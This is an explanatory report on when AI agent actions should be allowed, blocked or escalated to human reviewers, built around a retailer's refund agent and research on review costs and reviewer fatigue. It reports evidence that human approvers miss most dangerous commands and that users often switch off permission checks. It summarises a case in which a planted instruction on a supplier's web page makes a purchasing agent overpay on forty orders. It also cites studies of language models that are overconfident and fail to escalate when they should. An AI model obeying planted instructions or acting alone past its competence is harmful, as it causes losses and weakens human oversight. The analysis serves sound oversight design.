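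*Minimizing the externalities variance in a LCFS-PR M/G/1 queue under various constraints* (2023) explains that the classic remedy is to charge each arrival for the expected loss it causes to others. A company could charge its teams this way for the cases their agents escalate. Wang and Rachev build the same charge into the gate, which adds the extra delay to other cases to the review fee for each escalation. The total rises with the backlog, so the gate should escalate only riskier cases when the queue is long. Their evidence comes from mathematics and simulations, with no data from a working review team.

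The retailer can measure the delay a case caused by replaying its log without that case and adding up the time the others would have saved. *Externalities in queues as stochastic processes* (2022) defines the delay this way and finds that it grows faster than the length of the review, so a ten-minute review delays others by more than twice as much as a five-minute review in the same place in the queue.

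At 18 cases an hour, a second reviewer would cut the mean time per case from 30 minutes to just under four. This would save about 7.9 hours of waiting for each hour the reviewer is on duty. At 60 cents per hour of waiting, that saving is worth only $4.72, far less than the reviewer's $40 hourly wage. Hiring a second reviewer would be worthwhile if each hour of delay cost more than about $5, as it might for a payment that a supplier needs before shipping an order.

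### Decisions that come too late

Some actions lose their value if they wait too long. In Besanson's example, a purchasing agent's orders of €50,000 or more wait up to ten minutes for a person to decide. If nobody decides in time, the system denies the order.

In the one-reviewer queue, the chance that a case takes longer than t hours is:

P(longer than t) = e^(−(μ − λ) × t)

With a ten-minute limit, 19% of cases would expire if 10 arrived an hour, and 72% would if 18 did. This assumes that expired cases stay in the queue. If they left, the queue would be shorter and fewer cases would expire.

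Besanson treats escalation as ineffective when the expected wait is longer than the time available. That test is too lenient, because at 10 cases an hour the mean time is only six minutes, but almost a fifth of decisions miss the limit. An organisation should measure the share of decisions that miss the limit as well as the mean time.

If the retailer denied refund requests still waiting for review after ten minutes, each expired request from an honest customer would cost it $10, the same as a false block. At 18 cases an hour, that would add about $7 to the expected cost of escalating a legitimate refund. The example leaves this cost out because refunds can wait.

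### A review is worth the decisions it improves

A reviewer who approves a legitimate refund has produced the same result as no gate would have, only later and for $5. Reviews create value only when they change a decision for the better:

value of reviews = harmful actions stopped × severity − legitimate actions refused × cost of a refusal − reviews × cost of a review

Of the retailer's 462 reviews, 56 stop a harmful refund. The other 406 let through refunds that would also have run without a gate, 392 of them legitimate and 14 harmful. The reviews cost $2,310, or about $41 for each harmful refund stopped. That is worth paying to avoid a $150 loss, but the result depends on reviewers catching 80% of the harmful refunds they see.

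### A study of 1,053 reviewers

Anthropic published a test of human review in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm.

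The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the comparison follows from these totals:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 |
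| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Asking a person about every command the classifier allowed would have raised the number of harmful commands stopped from 937 to 943, because people caught only about 5% of the ones the classifier missed. The value of a review depends on which harmful commands the classifier has already stopped.

Testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people at different points in a session. Anthropic doesn't say whether the position of the command was random. If it wasn't, some of the fall might reflect the kind of tester who got through 50 prompts, perhaps by clicking quickly.

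The sample is too large for chance alone to explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%. The setting is a bigger problem because the testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and people may read more carefully when a mistake would destroy their own work. Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. A single, clearly dangerous command is probably easier for a classifier to catch than an ambiguous one, and the same classifier had missed 81% of unsafe actions in the independent test on ambiguous operations tasks.

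The study is good evidence that people who approve commands while doing other work can miss obvious dangers. It is weaker evidence about the retailer's reviewers, who only review, can look up the order, and work through a queue in which 15% of cases are harmful. The retailer could measure how often its reviewers catch harmful cases by occasionally mixing test cases with known answers into the queue.

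### What approval rates show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many people click without reading, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. The approval rate alone can't show whether users read the prompts, because if 2% of commands were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 98%.

The retailer's reviewers approve 406 of 462 cases, or 88%. If they stopped reading the cases and refused 12% at random, the approval rate would still be 88%, but they would stop only about eight harmful refunds instead of 56 and would refuse about 48 honest customers. After paying for the reviews, the retailer would lose about $1,500 a month instead of gaining $6,090.

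An approval rate sets an upper limit on how many decisions the reviews can have improved. If people approve 97% of prompts, they can have stopped something harmful in at most 3%. That is at least 33 prompts for each useful refusal, and more if some refusals were mistakes or matters of taste.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. This is evidence that people engage with some requests for approval, but not that they are good at finding dangers in them, since someone may reject a plan because they want a different feature. A plan also gives more context than a command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Approving one plan instead of thirty commands would reduce interruptions, though the agent could still carry out a sensible plan in a harmful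 way.

### Evidence on fatigue

Independent research also suggests that people pay less attention to repeated prompts, but it doesn't provide a measured rate of decline to compare with Anthropic's. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful the longer they used an agent. They said they approved familiar prompts almost automatically and, under time pressure, sometimes didn't review an action at all. These self-reports help explain a high approval rate, but they don't show how many dangerous actions people approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* summarises older computer security research, which found that few users paid attention to permission screens when installing an app and that people tended to accept consent boxes that looked familiar. It also found that the effectiveness of warnings depended strongly on their design.

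If a reviewer's attention runs out, extra escalations can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of cases and then gets worse with each further one. The fewest dangerous actions got through when the gate escalated between 64% and 72% of actions, depending on the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 50 cases, 22% of dangerous actions got through at the best setting and 39% when the gate escalated everything. Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue and is not a finding about real people.

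Reviewers may also check less when they aren't tired. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each case and checks it properly only if the chance of an error is above a threshold:

checking threshold = cost of a minute of review ÷ (rate at which checking removes risk × loss from a missed error)

Suppose a missed error costs $150 and checking removes the remaining risk at a rate of 0.5 a minute. When a minute of review costs 75 cents, the reviewer checks any case with more than a 1% chance of an error. If a long queue raises the cost to $3, the threshold rises to 4%. This is a sensible response to the queue, but a catch rate measured on a quiet day may be too high for a busy one.

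Some users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the system to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' access to files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing the command that would run a script but not what the script would do. Too many escalations can therefore lead to harm from later actions that nobody reviews.

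### The source of the 70–75% figure

Articles about agents often cite a McKinsey estimate that human oversight makes up 70–75% of an agent's variable running costs. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, writes in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that McKinsey found this for a banking customer-service agent. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* cites the same range from a later McKinsey report.

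The range comes from McKinsey's 2026 article *Where AI agents pay off*. McKinsey gives it as typical of an agent doing a customer service task in banking, where tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) are frequently only 20–25% of variable costs. The article's text doesn't describe the data behind the range, so it is best treated as a consultancy's estimate for closely supervised work, not a measurement of one bank's agent.

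The range also excludes fixed costs, such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. In another McKinsey example, an agent that signs up 2,500 bank customers a year costs $10,000–15,000, and one that signs up twice as many costs $15,000–20,000. The extra 2,500 customers add about $5,000, or $2 each. If oversight were 70–75% of that $2, it would be only about 23–38% of the total cost for 2,500 customers.

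McKinsey expects experts to review 10–20% of cases in this kind of work. Combining these figures gives a cost of roughly $7–15 per review. The estimate is rough because it applies the customer-service range to a different task, but it suggests that the retailer's $5 is not excessive.

A company can have a high oversight share without reviewing too much. If oversight made up 72.5% of variable costs and tokens 22.5%, halving the price of tokens would raise the oversight share to about 82%, even if the number of reviews stayed the same. The share also leaves out the losses that reviewers prevent. Pan argues that banks need evidence of where intervention catches serious problems, changes proposed actions or only adds delay. That evidence would be more useful than the oversight share for deciding what to review.

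The Tribune reports that McKinsey recommends checking a sample of outputs instead of every one to cut costs, with a caution about regulated work. Sampling would suit an internal note that someone can correct later. It would work less well for the retailer's refunds, because the retailer can recover only some of the money once it has been paid.

### The escalated account of the refund agent

Compared with having no gate, the retailer's 462 escalations are worth:

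56 × $150 − 462 × $5 = $8,400 − $2,310 = $6,090

The 392 legitimate refunds aren't counted as gains in this sum because they would earn $4 each with or without the gate. The 14 harmful refunds that reviewers miss would also have run without the gate. If reviewers wrongly refused 5% of the legitimate refunds, at $10 each, the sum would fall by about $196.

The catch rate matters much more:

| Reviewers' catch rate | Harmful refunds stopped | Escalated account |
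|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56 | $6,090 |
| 40% | 28 | $1,890 |
| 22% | 15.4 | $0 |
| 13.6% | 9.5 | −$882 |
| 5% | 3.5 | −$1,785 |

If the retailer's reviewers performed like Anthropic's testers, it would do better to let all 462 refunds run without review.

The account also depends on the queue. The cost of one more escalation is too high a price for a whole batch, because each case removed shortens the queue for the rest. At 19 cases an hour, one more escalation costs $14, and charging that for every refund would put the account too low, at $1,932. With a reviewer on duty around the clock and 18 cases an hour from all the company's agents, removing all 462 refunds would save about $4.27 each, less than the flat rate of $5. The account would then be about $6,430, so the flat rate slightly understates the value of the reviews.

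Against the no-agent baseline, the legitimate refunds do count as gains, while stopping a harmful refund again avoids no loss:

392 × $4 − 14 × $150 − 462 × $5 = −$2,842

The escalated refunds lose money on this baseline because a $5 review costs more than the $4 the agent saves on a legitimate refund.

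## When to allow, block or escalate

A gate should make the ruling with the highest expected value, given the chance p that the action is harmful. Let V be the gain from a legitimate action that runs, L the loss from a harmful one, B the cost of a false block, c the cost of an escalation and r the reviewers' catch rate. If reviewers approve every legitimate action, as they do in the retailer's example, the three rulings are worth:

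allow = (1 − p) × V − p × L

block = −(1 − p) × B

escalate = (1 − p) × V − p × (1 − r) × L − c

Escalating an action instead of allowing it costs c and prevents an expected loss of p × r × L. It is therefore better than allowing when:

p > c ÷ (r × L)

Escalating instead of blocking gains V + B whenever the action is legitimate, but it costs c and lets through the harmful actions that reviewers miss. It is better than blocking when:

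p < (V + B − c) ÷ (V + B + (1 − r) × L)

For the refund agent, V is $4, L is $150, B is $6, c is $5 and r is 80%. Escalating is better than allowing above 5 ÷ 120 = 4.2% and better than blocking below 5 ÷ 40 = 12.5%. The gate should therefore allow refunds below 4.2%, escalate those between 4.2% and 12.5%, and block those above 12.5%.

| Chance of harm | Allow | Escalate | Block | Best ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
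| 2% | $0.92 | −$1.68 | −$5.88 | Allow |
| 5% | −$3.70 | −$2.70 | −$5.70 | Escalate |
| 10% | −$11.40 | −$4.40 | −$5.40 | Escalate |
| 20% | −$26.80 | −$7.80 | −$4.80 | Block |

The example uses a refund handled by a member of staff from the start as its zero point, so even the best ruling on a doubtful refund is a loss relative to that baseline.

By this rule, the retailer's gate is right on average about the refunds it allows, of which only 0.3% are harmful, and those it blocks, of which 51% are harmful. But 15% of the refunds it escalates are harmful, which is above the 12.5% threshold. If the gate can't distinguish the harmful refunds from the others among these 462, the retailer should block them all. Compared with having no gate, blocking them would be worth 70 × $150 − 392 × $10 = $6,580 a month, or $490 more than reviewing them.

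However, some of the 462 refunds may be much riskier than the average. Suppose the gate can identify 62 such refunds, of which 40 are harmful, while only 30 of the other 400 are. Blocking the 62 and reviewing the 400 would be worth $7,380, which is $1,290 more than reviewing all 462.

### Reviewers who miss too much

Without reviewers, the retailer should allow refunds below a 6.25% chance of harm and block those above it:

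(V + B) ÷ (V + B + L) = 10 ÷ 160 = 6.25%

The range for escalation lies around this point and narrows as reviewers miss more. It disappears when the catch rate falls to:

c × (V + B + L) ÷ [L × (V + B)] = 5 × 160 ÷ 1,500 = 53%

| Catch rate | Escalation beats allowing above | Escalation beats blocking below | Range for escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3% | 50% | 3.3% to 50% |
| 80% | 4.2% | 12.5% | 4.2% to 12.5% |
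| 60% | 5.6% | 7.1% | 5.6% to 7.1% |
| 13.6% | 24.5% | 3.6% | None |

The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's testers, who were coding, not reviewing refunds. If the retailer's reviewers did no better, no refund would be worth escalating. At a 6.25% chance of harm, a review would cost $5 and prevent an expected loss of only $1.28.

The thresholds also depend on the size of the refund. If the retailer recovers a quarter of any fraudulent payment and its other costs stay the same, they are:

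| Refund | Loss if harmful | Allow | Escalate | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $15 | Below 40% | Never | Above 40% |
| $200 | $150 | Below 4.2% | 4.2% to 12.5% | Above 12.5% |
| $2,000 | $1,500 | Below 0.4% | 0.4% to 1.6% | Above 1.6% |

Refunds below about $22 are never worth a $5 review. The thresholds for the $2,000 refund are probably too strict, because refusing it to an honest customer is likely to cost more than $6 in goodwill. If that refusal cost $60, escalating would be better than blocking as long as the chance of harm was below 16%.

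A reserve budget, which charges each risky action against a fixed sum, can give a different answer because it compares running an action only with a safe default. If the default for a $2,000 refund is a person's approval, a refund with a 10% chance of harm goes to a reviewer when it doesn't fit the budget. At the original prices, review would lose $31.40 on average, compared with $5.40 for blocking the refund.

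A busy review queue has a similar effect to a low catch rate. If the queue raises the cost of one more escalation to $14, the retailer should stop escalating altogether, because a review would cost more than the $10 it saves by not blocking an honest customer.

### The reject option

The idea that a classifier should sometimes decline to decide comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes how the error rate changes as the machine rejects more cases.

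*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two classes. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the classifier should reject a case, meaning decline to classify it, when the probability of either class lies between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it classifies a case only when one class has a probability above 80%.

The refund rule has the same form, but its two errors have different costs. Allowing a harmful refund costs $150, and blocking a legitimate one costs $10 compared with allowing it. If reviewers were perfect, the retailer would escalate refunds with a probability of harm between 5 ÷ 150 = 3.3% and 1 − 5 ÷ 10 = 50%. If reviewers miss some harmful refunds, the upper limit falls much more than the lower one rises, because the retailer pays for the review and still loses money on the refunds they miss.

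Some organisations can review only a fixed number of cases. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method by Pietraszek that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of cases left unclassified below a limit. If its reviews are limited, the retailer should start with refunds that have about a 6.25% chance of harm. Reviewing one of these is worth $2.50 more than the better of allowing and blocking it, and this advantage falls to zero at 4.2% and 12.5%.

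### Unequal costs and a common baseline

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general principle of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. Under this principle, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment as fraud even though it is probably legitimate. For the same reason, the retailer should block a $200 refund that has an 80% chance of being legitimate.

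Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. The cost table for a well-known German credit dataset assigned a cost of 1 to rejecting a good customer and 0 to rejecting a bad one. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same amount of money either way. The table counted the missed profit as a cost of refusing, but valued a repaid loan at zero.

The retailer could make a similar mistake with false blocks. If it set B at $10, the cost of a false block compared with letting the refund run, and also kept the $4 gain in V, it would count the lost gain twice. The upper limit for escalation would rise from 12.5% to 20.5%, and the retailer would review many refunds that it should block.

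### What information is worth

A review provides information, and decision theory sets an upper limit on what that information is worth. Ronald Howard showed how to put a price on information in a 1966 paper (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). He imagines a clairvoyant who can reveal an uncertain fact. The most a decision-maker should pay the clairvoyant is the expected value of the best decision with that knowledge minus the expected value of the best decision without it.

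In Howard's example, a company is bidding for a contract. It doesn't know its own costs, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anywhere from 0 to 2. Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing its own costs, although the range is only twice as wide. If the company knows the rival bid, it can decide whether it wants the contract and how little it needs to undercut the rival by. If it knows only its own costs, it still doesn't know whether it will win.

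For a refund with a 2% chance of harm, the best decision without more information is to allow it. Perfect information would prevent an expected loss of 0.02 × $150 = $3, so a $5 review can't be worthwhile however good the reviewer is. At a 6.25% chance of harm, perfect information is worth $9.38. A reviewer who catches 80% of harmful refunds provides $7.50 of that value, so the $5 review is worthwhile.

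A cheaper check can be worth its cost even when human review isn't. Suppose a 20-cent search of delivery records identifies half of harmful refunds and never flags an honest one. If each refund has a 2% chance of being harmful, the search prevents an expected loss of $1.50 per refund, for a net gain of $1.30. An organisation should therefore consider what the gate or the agent can find out before escalating to a person.

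*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out how long an agent should keep looking for a missing answer before asking someone. The best policy is to ask after a certain number of failed searches, and that number rises with the cost of asking. In one example, the agent asks immediately if asking costs 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60.

Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, study a similar choice in quality checks, where an AI system scores some items and a person verifies only those for which the extra information is worth its cost. In their simulations, this cost up to 36% less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper. The saving was largest when human review was moderately priced, since very cheap reviewers can check everything and very expensive ones are rarely worth using. Their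 method tests whether the error rate in a whole population is too high, so it can't be used directly to decide on single actions, and it assumes that the human reviewers are always right.

### Whether models follow the rule

In some systems, the agent itself decides when to escalate. Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo and Harang Ju tested how well language models do this in *Act or Escalate?*. Their rule compares only acting and escalating, and it assumes that the person is always right. The agent should escalate when its probability of being correct is below:

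1 − cost of an escalation ÷ cost of an error

At the retailer's prices, this is 1 − 5 ÷ 150 = 96.7%, which means escalating when the chance of harm is above 3.3%.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for an expert that can be wrong. A junior AI agent can hand its task to a more capable senior one, which is right with probability q, and q replaces the 1 in the formula. If the senior is right 95% of the time, the retailer's threshold would fall to 91.7%. The threshold is higher early in a long task, because handing it over then saves the junior more steps.

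DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models from four families to make yes-or-no predictions, mostly based on records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth task, based on moral dilemmas, served as a separate check. Each prompt included a simple statistical clue and its accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

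The researchers calculated each model's implicit threshold, which is the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The thresholds ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means the line fitted to the results predicts more than 50% escalation even with perfect accuracy. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. For example, GPT-5-nano had a threshold of 91%, far above that of the larger GPT-5-mini.

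These differences matter because the right threshold depends on how much an error costs relative to an escalation. A threshold of 53% is right if an error costs about twice as much as an escalation, and 92%, the figure for Llama 4 Maverick, is right if it costs about 12 times as much. The retailer's errors cost 30 times as much as an escalation. Switching models could therefore greatly change the retailer's escalation rate, even under the same policy.

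The models also misjudged their own accuracy. To estimate what a model believed, the researchers removed the clue and compared its escalation rate with its rates at known levels of accuracy. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan decisions and 27 points too high on some toxic comments.

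If an agent overestimates its accuracy, its threshold for acting alone in effect falls by the same number of points. An overestimate of five points would lower the retailer's threshold from 96.7% to 91.7%, so the agent would act alone on refunds with up to an 8.3% chance of harm. If reviewers catch 80% of harmful refunds, failing to escalate a refund at that limit loses $5 on average.

### Prompts and training

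DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the models' behaviour. They told two of them that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation, which means a model should escalate when its answer has less than a 75% chance of being right. They also let the models reason for longer before deciding. The table gives the share of decisions that followed this rule.

| Model | No change | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
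|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs alone had no effect on Qwen but improved GPT-5-mini by 11.1 points, perhaps because GPT-5-mini still does some reasoning at its lowest setting. The paper's introduction reports no effect, which is true only of Qwen. Stating the costs and allowing more reasoning worked best for both models, though the tests with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250.

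Training worked even better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice almost every time, including on the film predictions, which were not in its training data.

This is good evidence that a model can learn the calculation, but the prompt gave it the accuracy, which is the hardest part to know in practice. When the researchers removed that information, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. That did little harm when the penalty for an error was extremely low or high, because the right choice was then obvious. When the penalty for an error was four times that for an escalation, only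 48% to 68% of the model's choices were right.

A few lines of ordinary code in the gate can do this arithmetic reliably, so a retailer doesn't need to train a model for it. The retailer does need a good estimate of p, and the study suggests that it shouldn't rely on the agent's own estimate.

### Errors in the estimated chance of harm

The rule works as intended if p is calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the refunds given a 5% chance of harm are harmful. Suppose the gate gives a group of refunds a 3% chance of harm when 9% are harmful. It will allow them all, and the retailer will lose $5.80 per refund compared with reviewing them.

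No real gate has perfectly accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) finds that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class.

However, small errors in the estimated chance of harm often cost little. The ruling depends only on which side of a threshold the estimate falls, so confusing 0.1% with 1% doesn't change the ruling on a $200 refund. Mistakes close to a threshold also cost little because the two rulings have almost the same expected value there. Allowing a refund with a 4.5% chance of harm, when the gate should have escalated it, loses only 40 cents on average.

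A change in the base rate can make a good estimate wrong. If harmful and legitimate cases each look the same as before and only their proportions change, Elkan's correction is to multiply the odds of harm by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. For example, if the retailer's base rate rises from 2% to 4%, a refund that had a 4% chance of harm now has a 7.8% chance, so the gate should escalate it instead of allowing it. If swindlers have also changed their methods, the correction isn't enough and the gate needs new data.

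An organisation can also avoid relying on the probabilities themselves. Elkan notes that some classifiers give probabilities that are too extreme but still rank cases in roughly the right order. The retailer could try different pairs of cut-off scores on past refunds with known outcomes and keep the pair that produces the highest value. This test would also need outcomes for refunds that the gate normally blocks.

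*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejecting a case because it is ambiguous from rejecting it because it is new. The gate might assign a 1% chance of harm to a refund to a new type of gift card simply because nothing in its data resembles it. The three-way rule would allow the refund, but a separate test for unfamiliar requests would send it to a person, who might also provide the first useful data on such refunds.

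### When unreviewed errors spread

The three-way rule values each action separately, which fails when one error leads to others. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a planted instruction to ignore a rival. The agent then overpays by 20% on forty orders before the monthly review. Checking one early order properly could have prevented most of the loss.

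They propose a simple model of this problem. Let a be the share of actions that run without review, c the cost of a review, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action before any spread, and β the strength of the spread:

average cost per action = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

If errors don't spread, β is zero and the best choice is to review everything or nothing, depending on whether h is larger than c. If they do spread, each unreviewed action becomes more harmful as the unreviewed share grows. When h is smaller than c, the cost is lowest at:

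a = (c − h) ÷ (2 × β × h)

If the result is above 1, the organisation should review nothing. Otherwise it should review some actions and let the rest run.

When β is 1.5 and the harm is a third of the review cost, the book's formula gives 67% as the share of actions that should run unreviewed, so the organisation should review a third of them. The book's example reports 78%, which is correct when the harm is 0.3 times the review cost. Using 78% would make little difference, since the average cost would be less than 1% above the minimum. With the same β, no review is best when the harm is at most a quarter of the review cost.

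If the retailer applied this model to all its proposals, the expected harm would be $3 and the ratio 0.6. With a β of 1.5, it should then review 78% of refunds. But the model treats every action alike, while the gate can separate risky refunds from safe ones. Among the refunds that the gate already allows, the expected harm is 48 cents, which gives a ratio of about 0.1. Even with a β of 1.5, reviewing those refunds would cost more than it saved.

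Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has yet estimated these quantities for a real system. They suggest starting with a week's log of an agent's actions, but that log may contain too few harmful actions to measure how errors spread.

The retailer can include spread in the three-way rule by adding the later losses to L. If stopping one harmful refund would also prevent three more like it, L is $600, and the gate should escalate above a 1.0% chance of harm and block above 3.8%.

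The gate makes another error if it values linked actions one at a time. Suppose a customer's $2,000 refund has a 30% chance of being fraudulent. The gate would block it, but it would allow a hundred separate $20 refunds to the same customer with the same chance of fraud, because it blocks a $20 refund only above a 40% chance. It would count the $10 benefit of serving one honest customer a hundred times. As with reserves, the gate should value these payments together.

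### Harms with no acceptable price

Some organisations don't want to accept certain harms, however large the gain. Setting L extremely high for these harms doesn't work well. As L rises, both thresholds fall towards zero unless reviewers are perfect, so the gate eventually blocks every action with even a tiny chance of causing the harm.

A more practical approach is to set fixed limits on types of action and use the expected-value rule within them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes escalating any action that is irreversible or over a spending limit, however confident the agent is. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes applying absolute prohibitions first, then allowing low-risk actions automatically and sending everything else to a person.

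The law may also limit which decisions can go unreviewed. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of decisions with legal effects on a person, and their model requires review of all of them, whatever the cost. The organisation can still calculate what such a limit costs so that managers know, though the cost doesn't make the limit wrong. If the retailer had to review a refund with a 1% chance of harm, it would pay $5 to prevent an expected loss of $1.20, so the requirement would cost $3.80.

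Mandatory review is a weak safeguard against a harm that an organisation will not accept under any circumstances, because even reviewers who catch 80% of harmful actions let 20% through. If the retailer never wants its agent to delete a customer's account, it should block the action or remove the agent's access to the tool.

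## Estimating what would have happened otherwise

The rule for allowing, escalating or blocking a refund depends on the chance of harm, and the avoided loss depends on how many blocked refunds would have been harmful. The retailer needs data to estimate both, but it learns how a refund turns out only if the refund goes through.

Data of this kind have selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for the cases somebody allowed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term, using bail as its main example. A US judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Court records show whether a released defendant committed another crime, but nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they compared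 judges with an algorithm, because they had no crime data for defendants the judges had jailed.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. When a model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the company could use the repayment record to see which of them was right. It had no repayment record for loans the officer had refused, so it couldn't tell whether the model would have been right to approve them. Likewise, the retailer can use its past refunds to check a stricter gate, but not a looser one.

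### Why a model of harm fails on blocked actions

Of the 9,340 refunds the retailer allowed, 30 were harmful. If the retailer used that rate to estimate how many of the 198 blocked refunds were harmful, it would expect fewer than one, but the actual number was 100.

A better model would use details such as the refund amount and the age of the account, but it would still go wrong if the gate or a reviewer had acted on information missing from its data. For example, a reviewer might refuse refund requests that include doctored photographs of damaged goods, while the log records only amounts and dates. The allowed refunds with the same amounts and dates would then look safe because the reviewer had removed the frauds.

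Recording everything the reviewer saw reduces this problem. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses a randomised trial of bail decisions in Utah in which the researchers had all the information available to the judges, including the written accounts of each arrest. That makes it plausible that no unrecorded reason influenced the decisions.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often fail under selective labels, even when the records are complete. These corrections give more weight to the allowed cases that resemble blocked ones. If a gate blocks every refund above $1,000, no allowed refund resembles a $2,000 one, so the corrections have no similar cases to give more weight to.

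The problem gets worse when a company trains each new model on data that the previous one filtered. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to learn only from the cases that the current model accepted. Michael Manapat, who worked on fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, gives an example in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. A company uses a fraud model to block payments for a year, then trains a second model with the same method and amount of data. The second model does much worse. Fraudsters change their methods, but Manapat says the main reason is that the first model had removed much of the fraud from the data.

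### Random release

The most direct way to estimate what blocked actions would have done is to let a small random share of them run. In Manapat's example, a system scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 that score above 50. It releases 5% of these at random, and 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20, so an estimated 80,000 of the payments the system would block are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below 50 and went through. The system's catch rate is therefore 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

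Suppose a larger company with the retailer's prices has 20,000 low-severity actions that its gate would block. It releases 2% of them at random, and 60 of the 400 released actions prove harmful. Each one stands for 50:

estimated harmful actions = 60 × 50 = 3,000

standard error of the 15% share = √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400) = 1.8 percentage points

95% interval = 15% ± 3.5 points, or about 2,300 to 3,700 harmful actions

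The 60 harmful actions cost $150 each, or $9,000 in total. The other 340 would have been false blocks at $10 each, so releasing them saves $3,400. The net cost of the experiment is $5,600.

At these prices, blocking all 20,000 actions would be worth 3,000 × $150 − 17,000 × $10 = $280,000, with an interval of about $168,000 to $392,000. Blocking is better than allowing even at the low end, so the company doesn't need a larger sample to make that choice. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many releases, and the harmful actions among them would cost about $36,000.

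The sample might be more useful for finding kinds of action that the gate shouldn't block. If 100 of the released actions were gift card refunds and only two were harmful, the gate should probably allow such refunds. The true rate of harm could still be as high as 7%, though, so the company should release more of these refunds before changing the rule.

Random release is less informative for a small company. The retailer blocks 198 refunds a month, so releasing 2% of them at random would give it about 48 cases a year. If half were harmful, the 95% interval for the harmful share would run from 36% to 64%.

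### Choosing which actions to release

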